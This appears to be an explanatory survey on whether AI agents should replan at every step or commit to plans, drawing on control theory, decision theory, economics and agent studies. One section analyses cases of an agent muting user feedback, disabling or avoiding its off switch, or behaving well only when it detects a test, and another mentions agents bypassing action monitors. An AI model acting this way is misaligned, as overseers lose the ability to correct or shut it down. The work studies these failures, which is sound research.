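*A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (Eslami and Yu, 2026) calculates the minimum time between switches that such a margin guarantees. The agent adopts one strategy when a score rises to h, adopts a second when the score falls to −h, and otherwise keeps its current strategy. If the score changes smoothly and by at most M per second, at least 2h/M seconds must pass between switches. If each reading of the score can be off by e, the guaranteed interval falls to 2(h − e)/M, so the margin h must be larger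 than the error e to guarantee any interval.

An agent booking the Boston trip could get stuck in the same way. If two flights cost about $300 and both fares move by a few dollars an hour, an agent that always prefers the cheaper one may keep changing its mind until both sell out. If it books and cancels each time, it also pays the fees. A language model usually chooses its output with some randomness, so it can switch plans even when its observations haven't changed.

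Forecasts that change at each replan cause a related problem. Baldivieso Monasterios and Trodden (2018), in *Model predictive control of linear systems with preview information*, study controllers that include a forecast of future disturbances in their plans, such as the wind a turbine will meet. Adding the forecast directly breaks the usual guarantees, because the remainder of the old plan was built on a forecast that the controller has since replaced. With adjusted terminal conditions and a limit on how much the forecast changes between steps, the system again settles in a region near its target, though this region is larger when the forecast may change more. In their examples, the controller that uses the forecast can still recover from a wider range of starting states than one that doesn't.

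### How strongly to respond to a noisy reading

An agent can also look often and respond gently. A simple model separates the two choices:

x(t+1) = x(t) − K · reading + drift

Here x is the error the agent wants to remove, the reading is x plus random noise, and K is the share of the reading that the agent corrects. With K = 1, the agent treats the latest reading as exact. The noise and the drift both average zero and are independent from step to step, with variances (average squared sizes) r and q respectively.

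After one step, a share 1 − K of the old error remains, and the agent has added K times the noise and one step of drift. The variance P of the error therefore settles where

P = (1 − K)²P + K²r + q, which gives P = (q + K²r) / (K(2 − K))

| Situation | Variance of the error at K = 1 | Variance of the error at K = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Slow drift, noisy readings (q = 0.01, r = 1) | 1.01 | 0.105 |
| Fast drift, accurate readings (q = 1, r = 0.01) | 1.01 | 5.26 |

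When drift is slow and readings are noisy, an agent that adopts each reading as its new estimate does almost ten times worse than one that moves its estimate only a tenth of the way toward the reading. Most of the first agent's error is noise from the readings. When drift is fast and readings are accurate, the second agent does five times worse than the first because its estimate falls behind. The best value of K, the fraction of the gap to correct, is about 0.095 with slow drift and noisy readings and 0.99 with fast drift and accurate ones. It depends only on the ratio of drift (q) to measurement noise (r).

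Facts about the world and a person's wishes can fall in different rows of this table. A fare may change every hour, but the airline's site lists it to the cent, so the agent should use the latest figure. A traveller's taste in hotels changes slowly, and one complaint about a lobby is weak evidence of it. An explicit instruction, such as the new date for the Boston trip, is accurate evidence of what the traveller wants, and the agent should give it full weight.

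### Late readings

Delay limits how strongly an agent can respond, even without noise or drift. With up-to-date readings, the error in this model shrinks to zero for any K between 0 and 2. K must stay below 1 if the readings are one step late, and below 0.618 if they are two steps late. For a delay of d steps, the limit is 2 sin(π/(4d + 2)), which is about 0.15 when d is 10.

At K = 1, an agent with up-to-date readings removes the whole error in one step. If the readings are one step late, an initial error of 10 follows the sequence 10, 10, 0, −10, −10, 0, which repeats forever. The agent keeps correcting errors it has already corrected, like someone who gets scalded after repeatedly turning up the heat in a shower that is slow to warm. If the readings are two steps late, the swings grow.

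Delay does more harm in the doubling example. If the readings are one step late and the controller applies −K times the reading, no value of K makes the error shrink to zero. A small K is too weak to stop the error from growing, and a larger K makes the error oscillate more and more widely.

The controller can avoid this by recording its own actions. It can then use the old reading and what it has done since to calculate where the system should be now, and respond to that. In 1957 Otto Smith proposed a controller that does this, and engineers still use the Smith predictor in processes with long delays. It works only as well as its model, because it relies on the model alone to estimate what has happened since the last reading.

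For a language-model agent, the equivalent is a record of requests whose results haven't appeared yet. An agent that reserves a hotel room, checks a list of bookings that updates every ten minutes, and finds nothing there may reserve a second room. Checking more often would make this worse unless the agent also accounts for its pending request.

### Keeping a plan and staying close to it

Tube MPC combines a plan with a simple feedback rule. The controller plans for an imaginary, undisturbed copy of the system. At each step, it measures how far the real system has strayed from that plan and adds a proportional correction. The "tube" is the region around the plan where this correction can keep the real system.

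In the doubling example, suppose that disturbances of up to 0.5 arrive at every step. Let z be the planned state, v the planned action and w the disturbance, and apply u = v − 1.5(x − z). The deviation e = x − z then follows

e(t+1) = 2e(t) − 1.5e(t) + w = 0.5e(t) + w

A deviation that starts at zero never exceeds 1. Without the correction, it could reach 511.5 after ten steps.

The plan has to leave room for these deviations. If the real error must stay within 15 and the real action within 10, the planned error must stay within 14. The planned action must stay within 8.5, because the correction can use up to 1.5. Without disturbances, the system can recover from any error below 10, but with the tighter limit on actions, the planned error must start below 8.5.

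In tube MPC, a system can follow a fixed plan and still run closed loop, because the correction uses every new measurement. An engineer can calculate the plan once and never revise it, or the controller can replan occasionally while the correction handles the steps in between.

Other methods plan for every possible disturbance or choose a full set of responses in advance, which usually takes far more computation. *A computationally efficient robust model predictive control framework for uncertain nonlinear systems* (Köhler, Soloperto and colleagues, 2019) calls tubes the practical compromise between performance and complexity. Its controller calculates the width of the tube as it plans. The tube is wider where the model is less certain, so the plan tends to avoid those areas.

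*Robust tracking MPC for perturbed nonlinear systems* (Polver, Limon and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to targets that change without warning. The controller chooses a temporary target that it can reach from its current state and a plan for getting there, with a penalty for the distance between the temporary target and the real one. Because the constraints depend only on the temporary target, a sudden change in the real one never leaves the controller without a plan that satisfies them. Once the real target stops changing, the system settles near it, or near the closest point it can reach. This helps when the goal changes while the agent is working, provided that someone can express the goal as a number and that it stays fixed between changes.

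A travel agent program could work in a similar way. Its plan might name the nine o'clock flight and say to take the next one that lands before noon if that flight is full. The rule would handle a small deviation like a sold-out flight without a new plan, but it wouldn't help if a storm closed the airport. Similarly, a tube gives no guarantee when a disturbance exceeds the size its designer assumed. Köhler and Zeilinger note that designing for much larger disturbances can make the controller overcautious or leave it with no legal plan.

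### How delay and switching add up in an AI agent

Eslami and Yu's theory covers AI agents that can choose actions, adjust a controller's settings, switch between controllers, call tools, or change the goal while the system runs. Control theory has a separate stability condition for each of the abilities beyond choosing actions, and Eslami and Yu combine those conditions into one.

Each controller has a Lyapunov function, which falls at a rate of at least γ while that controller is in charge. Changing controllers also changes which function applies, and the new one may start up to ν times higher. Two controllers that are each stable can therefore make a system unstable if the agent alternates between them too quickly. Delay slows the fall from γ to γ − βτ, where τ is the total delay and β measures how sensitive the system is to it. The average time between switches must then exceed

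ln ν / (γ − βτ)

In Eslami and Yu's simulated system, γ is 0.609, ν is 2.2 and β is 2.5. With no delay, the formula requires an average of at least 1.3 seconds between switches, and the simulation became unstable near that value. A delay of 0.1 seconds raises the requirement to 2.2 seconds, and a delay of 0.2 seconds raises it to 7.2 seconds. If the delay exceeds about 0.24 seconds, the theory does not guarantee stability at any switching rate.

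The total delay includes the time the agent spends sensing, reasoning and waiting for tools. An agent that thinks longer before each decision may decide better, but by this account it should also change strategy less often. Adjusting settings and revising goals use up the same margin, which Eslami and Yu call a stability budget. They point out that when several agents share a system, none of them can check it alone.

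The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so an agent that violates it may still be stable. The simulations used small systems of equations and no language model, and Eslami and Yu concede that constants such as β may be hard to establish for a language model. They also set ambiguity in human instructions to zero and leave it for later work, so the budget doesn't cover an agent that misunderstands its instructions.

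## The case for replanning after every observation

Advocates of replanning after every observation argue that nobody can foresee everything that will happen while a plan runs. They support this with results from control theory and decision theory, and some apply the same reasoning to what people want from an agent.

### One policy against every disturbance

A policy is a rule that chooses each action based on what the agent has observed so far, whereas a plan fixes the actions in advance. If disturbances are unknown but limited in size, one policy can succeed under all of them even when every fixed plan would fail under at least one.

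Suppose that in the doubling example the error starts at zero, and a disturbance w of up to 0.5 in either direction arrives at every step. After two steps the error is

x(2) = 2u(0) + u(1) + 2w(0) + w(1)

A fixed plan settles the first two terms in advance. If their sum is zero or more, two disturbances of +0.5 push the error to at least 1.5. If their sum is negative, two disturbances of −0.5 push it below −1.5. A policy that measures x and applies −2x cancels the accumulated error, so only the latest disturbance remains and the error never exceeds 0.5.

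The two cases differ in the order of "there exists" and "for every":

Plan: there exist u(0) and u(1) such that, for every w(0) and w(1), the error stays small.

Policy: there exists u(0) such that, for every w(0), there exists u(1) such that, for every w(1), the error stays small.

In the second statement, u(1) comes after w(0), so u(1) can depend on w(0). Similarly, a building can have a different key for each lock without having a master key that opens them all. *Synthesis of constrained robust feedback policies and model predictive control* (2023) writes the second case as a game in which the controller and an adversarial disturbance take turns. The best policy can't do worse than the best plan, because following the plan and ignoring all observations is itself a policy.

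An agent that replans at every step can still go wrong if it considers only fixed plans, as with the route that an obstacle might block. Suppose it must keep the error within 15 whatever the disturbances do. Any fixed five-step plan could end with an error of 15.5, so the agent finds no acceptable plan, although the −2x policy would easily meet the limit. *Feedback min-max model predictive control* calls such planning too conservative, and *Adaptive Robust Model Predictive Control via Uncertainty Cancellation* (2022) searches over policies to avoid such problems. According to the survey *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2025), predictions that allow for future feedback are also more realistic. But Mayne (2015), in *Robust and Stochastic MPC*, notes that searching over all policies is too complex, so engineers usually search a family of policies with a few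 adjustable numbers.

Observing at every step helps much less in a system where errors halve on their own at each step. The error there stays within 1 if the agent never observes and within 0.5 if it observes every time. The argument also depends on accurate measurements and on actions strong enough to cancel the disturbances.

### Good's theorem

The argument about disturbances considers only the worst case. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers expected utility, which is the average value of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces earlier versions of this result to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Janina Hosiasson.

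Let E stand for each thing the agent might learn, p(E) for its probability, and EU for expected utility. The theorem is

Σ p(E) · max EU(action | E) ≥ max EU(action)

An agent that looks first and then takes the best action for what it saw can't expect a worse result from its action than one that acts without looking, because it can always take the same action whatever it sees. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to a government that gives each US state the tax system that raises that state's income most. Total income can't be lower than under the best single national system.

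Suppose an agent is considering a hotel for the Boston trip. The room is worth +10 if the hotel is quiet, which has a probability of 0.7, and −10 if builders are at work. Booking without checking reviews is worth 4. Reading a reviews page first raises the value to 7 if the page is always right, and to 5 if it's right 80% of the time. If it's right only 60% of the time, the agent does best to book regardless of what the page shows, so the value stays at 4. Reading an unreliable page does no harm here because the agent can ignore it.

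The theorem has several conditions. Looking must use no resources, take no time and cause no missed opportunities. It must not change the outcomes, the available actions or what the agent values. The agent must also maximise expected utility, update its beliefs by the rules of probability, and be certain that it will do both. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) points out that exact updating is computationally intractable in general, and that any doubt about future updating can make it rational to refuse free information in some situation. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the theorem also fails for agents whose beliefs are too vague to express as exact probabilities, at least under plausible theories of how such agents should decide.

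Ahmed and Salow describe a stranger failure. A clock has one hand, which points to one of 60 unmarked positions, and an observer can judge its position only to within one. If the hand points to 53, the observer learns only that it points to 52, 53 or 54. Two of those numbers are even, so the observer becomes two-thirds confident that the number is even, which is wrong. The same thing happens at every position. Suppose the observer can pay 60 cents for a bet on "odd" or "even" that returns a dollar if correct. An observer who looks at the clock will always buy the losing bet, while one who doesn't look will buy neither. Some philosophers dispute this account of what the observer learns, but Ahmed and Salow need only the point that whether the theorem holds depends on what the observer learns.

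Language-model agents break the theorem's conditions in more ordinary ways. Every page an agent reads takes time and money, and an agent that obeys injected text isn't updating its beliefs by the rules of probability. Even when the theorem applies, it supports looking again, not necessarily changing the plan. The benefit is guaranteed only if the old plan remains an option.

### ReAct and the step-by-step loop

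The step-by-step design now common in language-model agents goes back to *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022). Language models of the time could reason in writing before answering a question, but they relied on what they had learned in training, so an invented fact early in the reasoning could make the rest of it wrong. ReAct lets the model look things up between reasoning steps.

In the agent loop, the model writes thoughts as well as tool requests. For example, it might note which fact it needs next. Thoughts change nothing outside the model, but the model can use them to make a plan, record progress, or revise the plan after an unexpected result. For question answering, ReAct prompts the model to write a thought before every action. For games with many actions, it lets the model decide when to write one.

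Yao and colleagues tested the method mainly on PaLM-540B, a Google model, giving it a few worked examples and a simple tool for searching Wikipedia. ReAct scored 60.9% on checking factual claims, compared with 56.3% for written reasoning without the tool. On questions that combine facts from several articles, it scored slightly lower than written reasoning alone, 27.4% against 29.4%. In a hand-checked sample of wrong answers to these questions, invented facts or reasoning caused 56% of the failures without the tool and none of ReAct's. But 47% of ReAct's failures were reasoning errors, including cases where the model kept repeating the same thoughts and actions. Another 23% came from searches that returned nothing useful.

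Yao and colleagues did not compare ReAct with a list of searches fixed in advance on these question sets, so their results show the value of outside facts more clearly than the value of choosing each search after seeing the last result. ReAct also did well in a text game about household tasks, but *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes this kind of success to worked examples that closely resembled the tasks, rather than to alternating thought and action.

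*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) makes a newer version of the argument in control-theory terms. It describes the model by itself as open loop, because the model's only memory between calls is what the harness puts back into its input. The harness closes the loop by returning results and errors. The paper defines control lag as the number of steps between the harness detecting a problem and the corrective information reaching the model. An agent that keeps acting during those steps can make the problem worse, so a shorter lag should make long tasks more reliable.

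As evidence, advocates of frequent replanning cite large score changes when only the harness changes. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of a set of software tasks in one harness and 55.4% in another. But the harnesses also differed in their tools and in how they prepared the model's input, so the gain doesn't measure the benefit of more frequent replanning.

### Human wishes as a moving target

Some AI safety researchers apply the control argument to an agent's goal. Like someone following a fixed plan, a developer who writes a complete goal at the start and never revises it depends on having foreseen every situation. New technology and unfamiliar circumstances change what people want. These researchers treat those changes as the disturbance and fresh information from people as the sensor reading.

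An agent can get this information from corrections, complaints and the choices people make, so it doesn't have to ask someone a question every few steps. The new information only has to reach the agent and change what it does.

Advocates extend the argument to AI systems that keep learning after release or help to improve themselves. Each round of learning might shift a system's goals slightly, and these shifts could add up even if the goals were perfect at the start. Developers would therefore test the system after each round and correct any drift.

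To correct drift, developers need a way to measure it, tests that can detect it, and a way to push the system back. The tests could examine the system's behaviour or its internal workings, and the correction could be further training. Feedback can work with only a rough model of the system, as long as the correction pushes in the right direction. Developers may also be able to pause the learning while they test, which is an advantage over engineers who control physical processes.

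However, the control argument needs a limit on the size of disturbances, and nobody has established how far one round of learning can shift a system's goals. The tests may also miss large drift if a system behaves well only when it detects a test.

### Why an agent might block its own correction

Unlike a thermostat, an agent that receives feedback about its goals can have an incentive to block that feedback. Suppose a travel agent program estimates what its user wants, updates the estimate from the user's messages, and always picks the action that scores best on its current estimate. Its current estimate is that the user wants the cheapest trip. If it predicts that the next message will shift the estimate toward comfort, then muting the chat scores better, because the new estimate would lead it to book a more expensive trip and the current one gives no credit for comfort.

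One proposed solution is for the agent to pursue what the user actually wants and treat its estimate of that as uncertain. The next message is then evidence about the agent's goal, so by Good's theorem the agent has a reason to read it.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turns this idea into a small game. A robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person decide. The robot's goal is to do whatever is best for the person, but it doesn't know how much the action is worth to them.

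Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and dropping the action is worth 0. If a person knows which case applies and decides correctly, asking them first has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6, because they stop the action whenever it would be bad.

Now suppose the person makes the wrong decision with probability e. They approve a good action with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, so asking is worth

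0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 20 × e = 6 − 14e

Asking is the best choice when the person's error rate, e, is below 3/7, or about 43%. If the person decides by coin flip, asking is worth −1, which is worse than dropping the action. If interrupting the person lowers the value of asking by 1, e has to be below about 36%, so whether to ask depends on how reliably people judge in practice.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person always decides correctly, asking is never worse than acting or switching off. It is strictly better if the robot thinks the action might be good and might be bad. For a person who makes mistakes, and a robot whose belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of asking is

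σ² × (how strongly approval rises with the action's value) − |μ| × (chance that the person overrules the robot)

The more uncertain an agent is, the more reason it therefore has to ask rather than decide alone. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to other kinds of belief and human error.

Sometimes an agent is right to decide alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. They also show that making a robot as unsure as possible for safety has a drawback, because a robot that is more uncertain than the evidence warrants has a stronger reason to ask but chooses worse actions.

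### When a confident agent stops listening

Neth shows that a small amount of human error can lead a confident agent to act without asking. In one example, an assistant believes that an expensive hotel is worth between −10 and 90 to its user, with every value in that range equally likely. Booking immediately has an expected value of 40, while asking first has an expected value of 40.5 if the user always answers correctly. If the user answers wrongly more than about 1.2% of the time, booking without asking is better by the assistant's calculation.

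This doesn't contradict Good's theorem, because Good's agent can hear the answer and still choose any action, whereas an agent that defers must do as the person says. With an error rate of 2%, the assistant in Neth's example loses nothing by listening to the user, but it would book the hotel even after hearing "no". Neth concludes that whether an agent lets people stop it depends on its starting beliefs about what they want, which may be as hard to specify correctly as the goal itself.

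Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, considers an agent that may have a programming error. In CIRL, the framework behind the off-switch game, a robot tries to satisfy human preferences that it has to learn. Carey's agent can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky action that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, and the person knows which value applies. There is a 10% chance that the agent's reward function has a sign error that makes it value the −50 outcome at +54.

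The faulty agent takes the risky action whatever the person advises. The person loses 50 this way in 5% of all games, an average loss of 2.5 per game, which is more than they could gain in the other games. An off switch doesn't help if the agent can ignore it. If the developer programs the agent to always obey the switch, the person can advise the safe action and switch off an agent that does anything else. They then gain 0.9 on average.

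But a faulty agent that can avoid the switch will do so, and the losses return. Carey also tries rewarding the agent for shutting down. A large reward makes even a sound agent shut itself down, and a reward that only offsets what it would lose by shutting down fails if avoiding the switch brings any extra benefit.

The guarantees of the off-switch game don't apply here because they depend on the agent having correct beliefs about the person's values. Good's theorem has a similar limit, since it measures the benefit of information by the agent's own beliefs and values. An agent with a sign error can read every message, update correctly and still do harm. Carey therefore recommends a small shutdown module that developers can verify separately and works even when other parts of the agent are wrong.

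Another objection applies once the agent has learned a lot. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, an encyclopedia entry on AI alignment, describes an AI that is unsure which of several goals is correct. When it sees people reaching for the off switch, it infers that it has been pursuing the wrong one. Suppose two equally likely goals remain. A compromise between them would achieve 4 out of 10 on either, while people left to themselves would achieve 6 on the right one. Given only those options, the AI should shut down. But if it could avoid shutdown, learn which goal is right and then achieve 9, it would have a reason to resist.

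Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the person's decision is the only source of information about the goal in their game. A robot with other sources might disable its off switch, learn from those sources and then decide for itself.

Giving the AI doubts about its goal that no evidence can settle does not help either. As Arbital explains, such an AI would average over the goals it still considers possible and pursue that average as if it were a fixed goal.

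Defenders of goal uncertainty reply that an AI that has correctly learned what people want doesn't need an off switch, so the danger arises only if it has learned the wrong thing. Critics answer that people want the switch in case the AI has learned the wrong thing. Both this dispute and Carey's example depend on whether the agent's method of learning leads to the right goal. If it does, continued updating is useful, but otherwise more observations can make the agent more confident in a mistake.

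An agent that only watches people may also stay uncertain about their goals. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that when an action is the best choice under two different goals, seeing a person take it may never make the agent certain which goal the person has. If the nine o'clock flight is both the cheapest and the earliest, a traveller who books it hasn't shown whether they care about price or time, but the agent could find out by asking.

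But asking people what they want works only if they know. In most control problems the engineer knows the target and the difficulty lies in reaching it, whereas people often work out what they want as they go. A traveller may approve an early flight and discover only at the airport how much they hate getting up at four. Asking them repeatedly the day before would have produced the same wrong answer. The options an agent offers and the questions it asks can also shape what people want, so their later feedback partly reflects what the agent did earlier.

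## The case for fixing the plan in advance

Advocates of fixed plans can accept that fresh observations are often useful and still object that an agent free to change course at any moment is hard to check in advance and easy for others to exploit. Such an agent also spends time and computation on replanning at every step, even when it ends up following its original plan.

### A plan that someone can read first

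An agent that writes a complete plan before acting gives a reviewer something to check. A step-by-step agent has no such plan, because it chooses each action after seeing the results of the previous ones. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025), a guide for developers, describes designs in which a planner writes the plan, a verifier inspects it and an executor carries it out. The verifier can be a person, another language model or an ordinary program. In the Boston trip example, a user who read the plan would notice that the agent was going to pay for both flights before checking whether the hotel had a room. Text on a web page also can't add steps to a plan that the agent fixed before reading the page.

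Some mistakes are visible only in the whole sequence of actions. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a program that checks each action just before it happens can't check actions the agent hasn't generated yet. It describes a study in which such checks blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. So far, only this one study supports the finding.

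*Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) automates the inspection of whole plans. The language model writes its plan in a small programming language, as a set of stages connected by tool calls and conditions. In one example, the plan looks up a reservation and cancels it if the customer booked within the last 24 hours. The airline also forbids cancelling a trip after the passenger has flown part of it, but the plan doesn't check for that. A verification program examines every path through the plan, finds the omission before the agent has called any tool, and sends the plan back for repair. It also checks that the plan can't get stuck halfway and that required follow-up steps always happen, such as reading a file back after writing it.

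Across 207 tasks and four models, Soteria's agents broke none of the formal rules, while every rival method broke at least one rule in 7% or more of the tasks in each set. But this was mostly due to a separate monitor that blocks forbidden calls during execution. On 50 airline tasks, checking the plans in advance cut violations only from 13 to 10 with one model and from 27 to 24 with another. Some plans never passed every check, and the model carrying out the plan could depart from it. Inspecting a plan therefore gives little protection unless software also enforces the plan or the rules behind it. The plan did help the agent decide what to do after the monitor blocked a call, and He and colleagues attribute much of the agents' higher success rate to this guidance.

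An inspector also needs correct rules. According to Dantas and colleagues, language models translating task descriptions into a formal planning language got the meaning right only 25% to 34% of the time on one benchmark. They had people check the rules by hand, which took a few hours for each set of tasks, and still found some errors later. Inspection by a person helps only if that person reads the plans and rejects the bad ones.

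Even a carefully reviewed plan may rest on facts that have since changed. A user might approve a $300 flight that costs $480 by the time the agent pays. The planner can allow for this with a condition, such as "pay if the fare is below $330, otherwise stop and ask". But a plan that covers every contingency soon becomes too large to inspect. If each of ten steps has three possible outcomes, and each outcome needs its own continuation, the plan has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible endings. The planner can shorten it with a step like "find a suitable alternative", but approving that step puts almost no limit on what the agent may do.

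Soteria partly avoids this problem by treating standard procedures, such as a cancellation or a refund, as single steps that the verifier has already checked. With these pre-checked steps, 65 of 68 plans passed verification, compared with 38 of 60 without them. This suits an airline's service desk, where most requests follow a known procedure. It would help less with a request that nobody has handled before.

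### When choosing afresh makes things worse

An agent with a perfect model and an unchanging goal should arrive at the same plan when it replans. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) shows an exception, which economists call time inconsistency. A planner who makes the best choice at every date can end up worse off than one bound by a rule if other people anticipate those choices.

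One of their examples is a flood plain. Suppose that living there is worth 10 to a group of families, that floods would do 40 in damage to their houses, and that a levee to prevent the damage would cost the government 25. A government that wants the best total outcome will build the levee once the houses are there, because 25 is less than 40. The families foresee this and build the houses, so the total is 10 − 25 = −15. If a law forbade the levee, the families would expect to lose 30 by moving in, so they would stay away and the total would be 0. The law therefore leads to a better total, even though building the levee is the best choice once the houses exist.

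Kydland and Prescott's best-known example concerns inflation. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004) sets it out in a form that is easy to put numbers into. Suppose that unemployment, in per cent, is

u = 6 − (π − πᵉ)

where π is inflation and πᵉ is the inflation people expected when they agreed their wages. The central bank would like unemployment of 4% and no inflation, so it tries to minimise (u − 4)² + π².

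| Expected inflation | Inflation the bank chooses | Unemployment | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, with a binding rule | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 0, with a free choice | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| 1, with a free choice | 1.5 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| 2, with a free choice | 2 | 6 | 8 |

If people expect no inflation, the bank's best choice is to surprise them with 1%. But people know what the bank wants, so they won't expect zero. Their expectations match the bank's choice only at 2%, where unemployment is back at 6% and the loss is twice what it would be under the rule.

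To see when this happens, let a₂ be the planner's later action and x₁ what other people do beforehand. The best rule satisfies

(direct effect of a₂) + (effect of expecting a₂ on x₁) × (value of a change in x₁) = 0

A planner who chooses afresh ignores the second term, because by then x₁ has happened. Choosing afresh is still optimal if either factor in that term is zero.

For an agent serving one person, at least one factor is often zero. Weather and sold-out flights don't depend on what anyone expects the agent to do, so they give it no reason of this kind to commit. The user does anticipate the agent's behaviour, but Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, explains that the problem also requires people's choices to affect others, as when taxpayers elsewhere pay for the levee. She notes that the households in these models are not a "team", because each looks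 after its own interests. An agent and a user who want exactly the same outcome are a team. The user has already chosen x₁ to suit their shared goal, so a small change in x₁ has no value and the second term is zero.

The argument does apply when the agent deals with third parties who can predict it. Suppose a hotel room is worth $300 to the user, who tells the agent to pay no more than $200. If the hotel knows the agent will reconsider, it can ask for $290 and wait, because the agent will eventually conclude that paying this is better than having no room. If the hotel knows the agent can't go above $200, it does better to accept $200 than to leave the room empty.

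But the hotel has to believe in the limit. Stokey shows that a central bank that can't bind itself may prefer to promise a fixed exchange rate, which the public can observe directly, even if another policy would control inflation more precisely. She also notes that a planner who deals with the same people repeatedly may keep its promises without a binding rule, in order to protect its reputation.

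Kydland and Prescott's rule can specify a different response to each observation instead of a fixed sequence of actions. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences reports that such a rule leads to better outcomes than free choice. A simple rule that ignores new circumstances may do worse than free choice after a large shock. Time inconsistency is therefore a reason to fix the agent's $200 limit in advance, but not its itinerary. The agent can still search again, switch hotels or react to a price cut within that limit.

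Stokey also argues for rules on grounds that don't depend on anyone's expectations. Policymakers are sometimes misguided or short-sighted, and a well-designed rule can restrain the bad ones a great deal while barely affecting the good ones. Similarly, a $500 cap on any single payment would rarely restrict an agent when it reasons well, but could save the user a lot of money when it reasons badly.

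### Settled questions

Good's theorem assumes that considering new information takes no time or other resources. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, instead assume that thinking takes time and that the world may change while the agent thinks. In their account, a plan saves thought by giving the agent a definite problem to solve and ruling out options that conflict with what it has already decided. Someone who has decided to attend a meeting has to work out how to get there, but doesn't have to weigh every other way to spend the hour. The agent loses this saving if the plan is always open to reconsideration.

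The philosopher Michael Bratman argued in a 1987 book that settled plans also let people coordinate. If the user's colleagues know that the user will land in Boston at noon, they can arrange the meeting for two o'clock. They can't do this if the agent may switch to a cheaper evening flight at any moment. A second agent that books the taxi also needs the arrival time to stay fixed.

Chen and colleagues report that language-model agents can lose track of earlier decisions or drift from their goal during long tasks. A written plan may therefore be particularly useful to these agents, since it gives the harness something to compare their actions with.

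Bratman and colleagues defend plans that can still change. They imagine a robot that brings a new picture tube to repair a computer display and finds a spare tube of a slightly different type already there. The spare might be a little better, but comparing the two could take longer than the difference is worth, so the robot may be right to use the one it brought. If it instead finds that someone has turned the contrast down, it should drop the plan and turn the contrast up. No robot can reconsider exactly when doing so is worthwhile, because finding that out takes some of the same thought. Making the robot less likely to reconsider pointlessly also makes it more likely to miss a good opportunity.

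They also recommend leaving plans partly unfinished, because details about the distant future often turn out to be wrong. The travel agent program could settle the dates and the flight now and choose the hotel later. The colleagues could then schedule the meeting, and the agent would have less to undo if a hotel closed.

### What rereading costs

The harness usually sends the model the whole transcript at every call. Suppose that the transcript grows by 1,000 tokens, the word fragments in which providers measure text, at every step. The agent reads 1,000 tokens at the first step, 2,000 at the second and 20,000 at the twentieth. In total it reads

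1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 1,000 × (20 × 21)/2 = 210,000 tokens

A 40-step task would take 820,000 tokens, almost four times as many as a 20-step task. If the agent instead planned once, let ordinary software run the tool calls, and read all the results at the end, it would read about 1,000 + 20,000 = 21,000 tokens for the 20-step task.

Caching shrinks this difference. The provider stores its computations for the part of the transcript that hasn't changed and charges less when the model reads that part again. If rereading costs a tenth of the normal price, the step-by-step agent's 190,000 reread tokens cost as much as 19,000 new ones. Adding its 20,000 new tokens brings the total to the equivalent of 39,000 tokens at full price. The planning agent's cost advantage falls from a factor of ten to less than two.

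Caching saves money only on the unchanged beginning of the transcript. If the harness shortens or rewrites an early passage, the model has to process everything after it at full price. Even with caching, the agent still has to wait for twenty model calls in a row. Del Rosario and colleagues add that once a strong model has made the plan, a smaller, cheaper model can often carry out the steps.

Two designs from 2023, before such caching was common, planned their tool calls up front. In ReWOO, the model writes all the calls at once, using labels for results it doesn't have yet. For example, one call can look up a flight time, and a later call can use the label for that result to book a taxi. Software runs the calls and fills in the labels, and the model then reads all the results and writes an answer. LLMCompiler also records which calls depend on which, so the software can run independent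 calls, such as flight and hotel searches, at the same time. An unexpected result can't change which calls ReWOO makes, but LLMCompiler can send the results back to the model for a new plan when the first one isn't enough.

### Late corrections

An agent that can't revise its plan also can't accept a late correction from its user, such as a new date for a trip to Boston. This is a serious objection to fixing a plan against all new information, but a developer can let user messages change the plan while preventing other observations from changing it. Soteria makes a new plan whenever a customer sends a message and uses it as a guide until the next message. Replanning this often made Soteria more expensive than competing systems on customer-service tasks, but it lets customers change their requests.

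Sometimes a user may want the agent to keep to a plan even when the user later asks to change it. *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (Strotz, 1955) studies people whose preferences shift as a date approaches. Suppose someone gives full weight to what happens today and half weight to anything later. Filing a tax return takes 6 units of effort and brings a benefit of 10 units the next day. A week ahead, filing looks worth (10 − 6)/2 = 2. On the day itself, it looks worth 10/2 − 6 = −1, so the person puts it off until tomorrow. If the agent asks every morning whether to file, the person will put it off every time.

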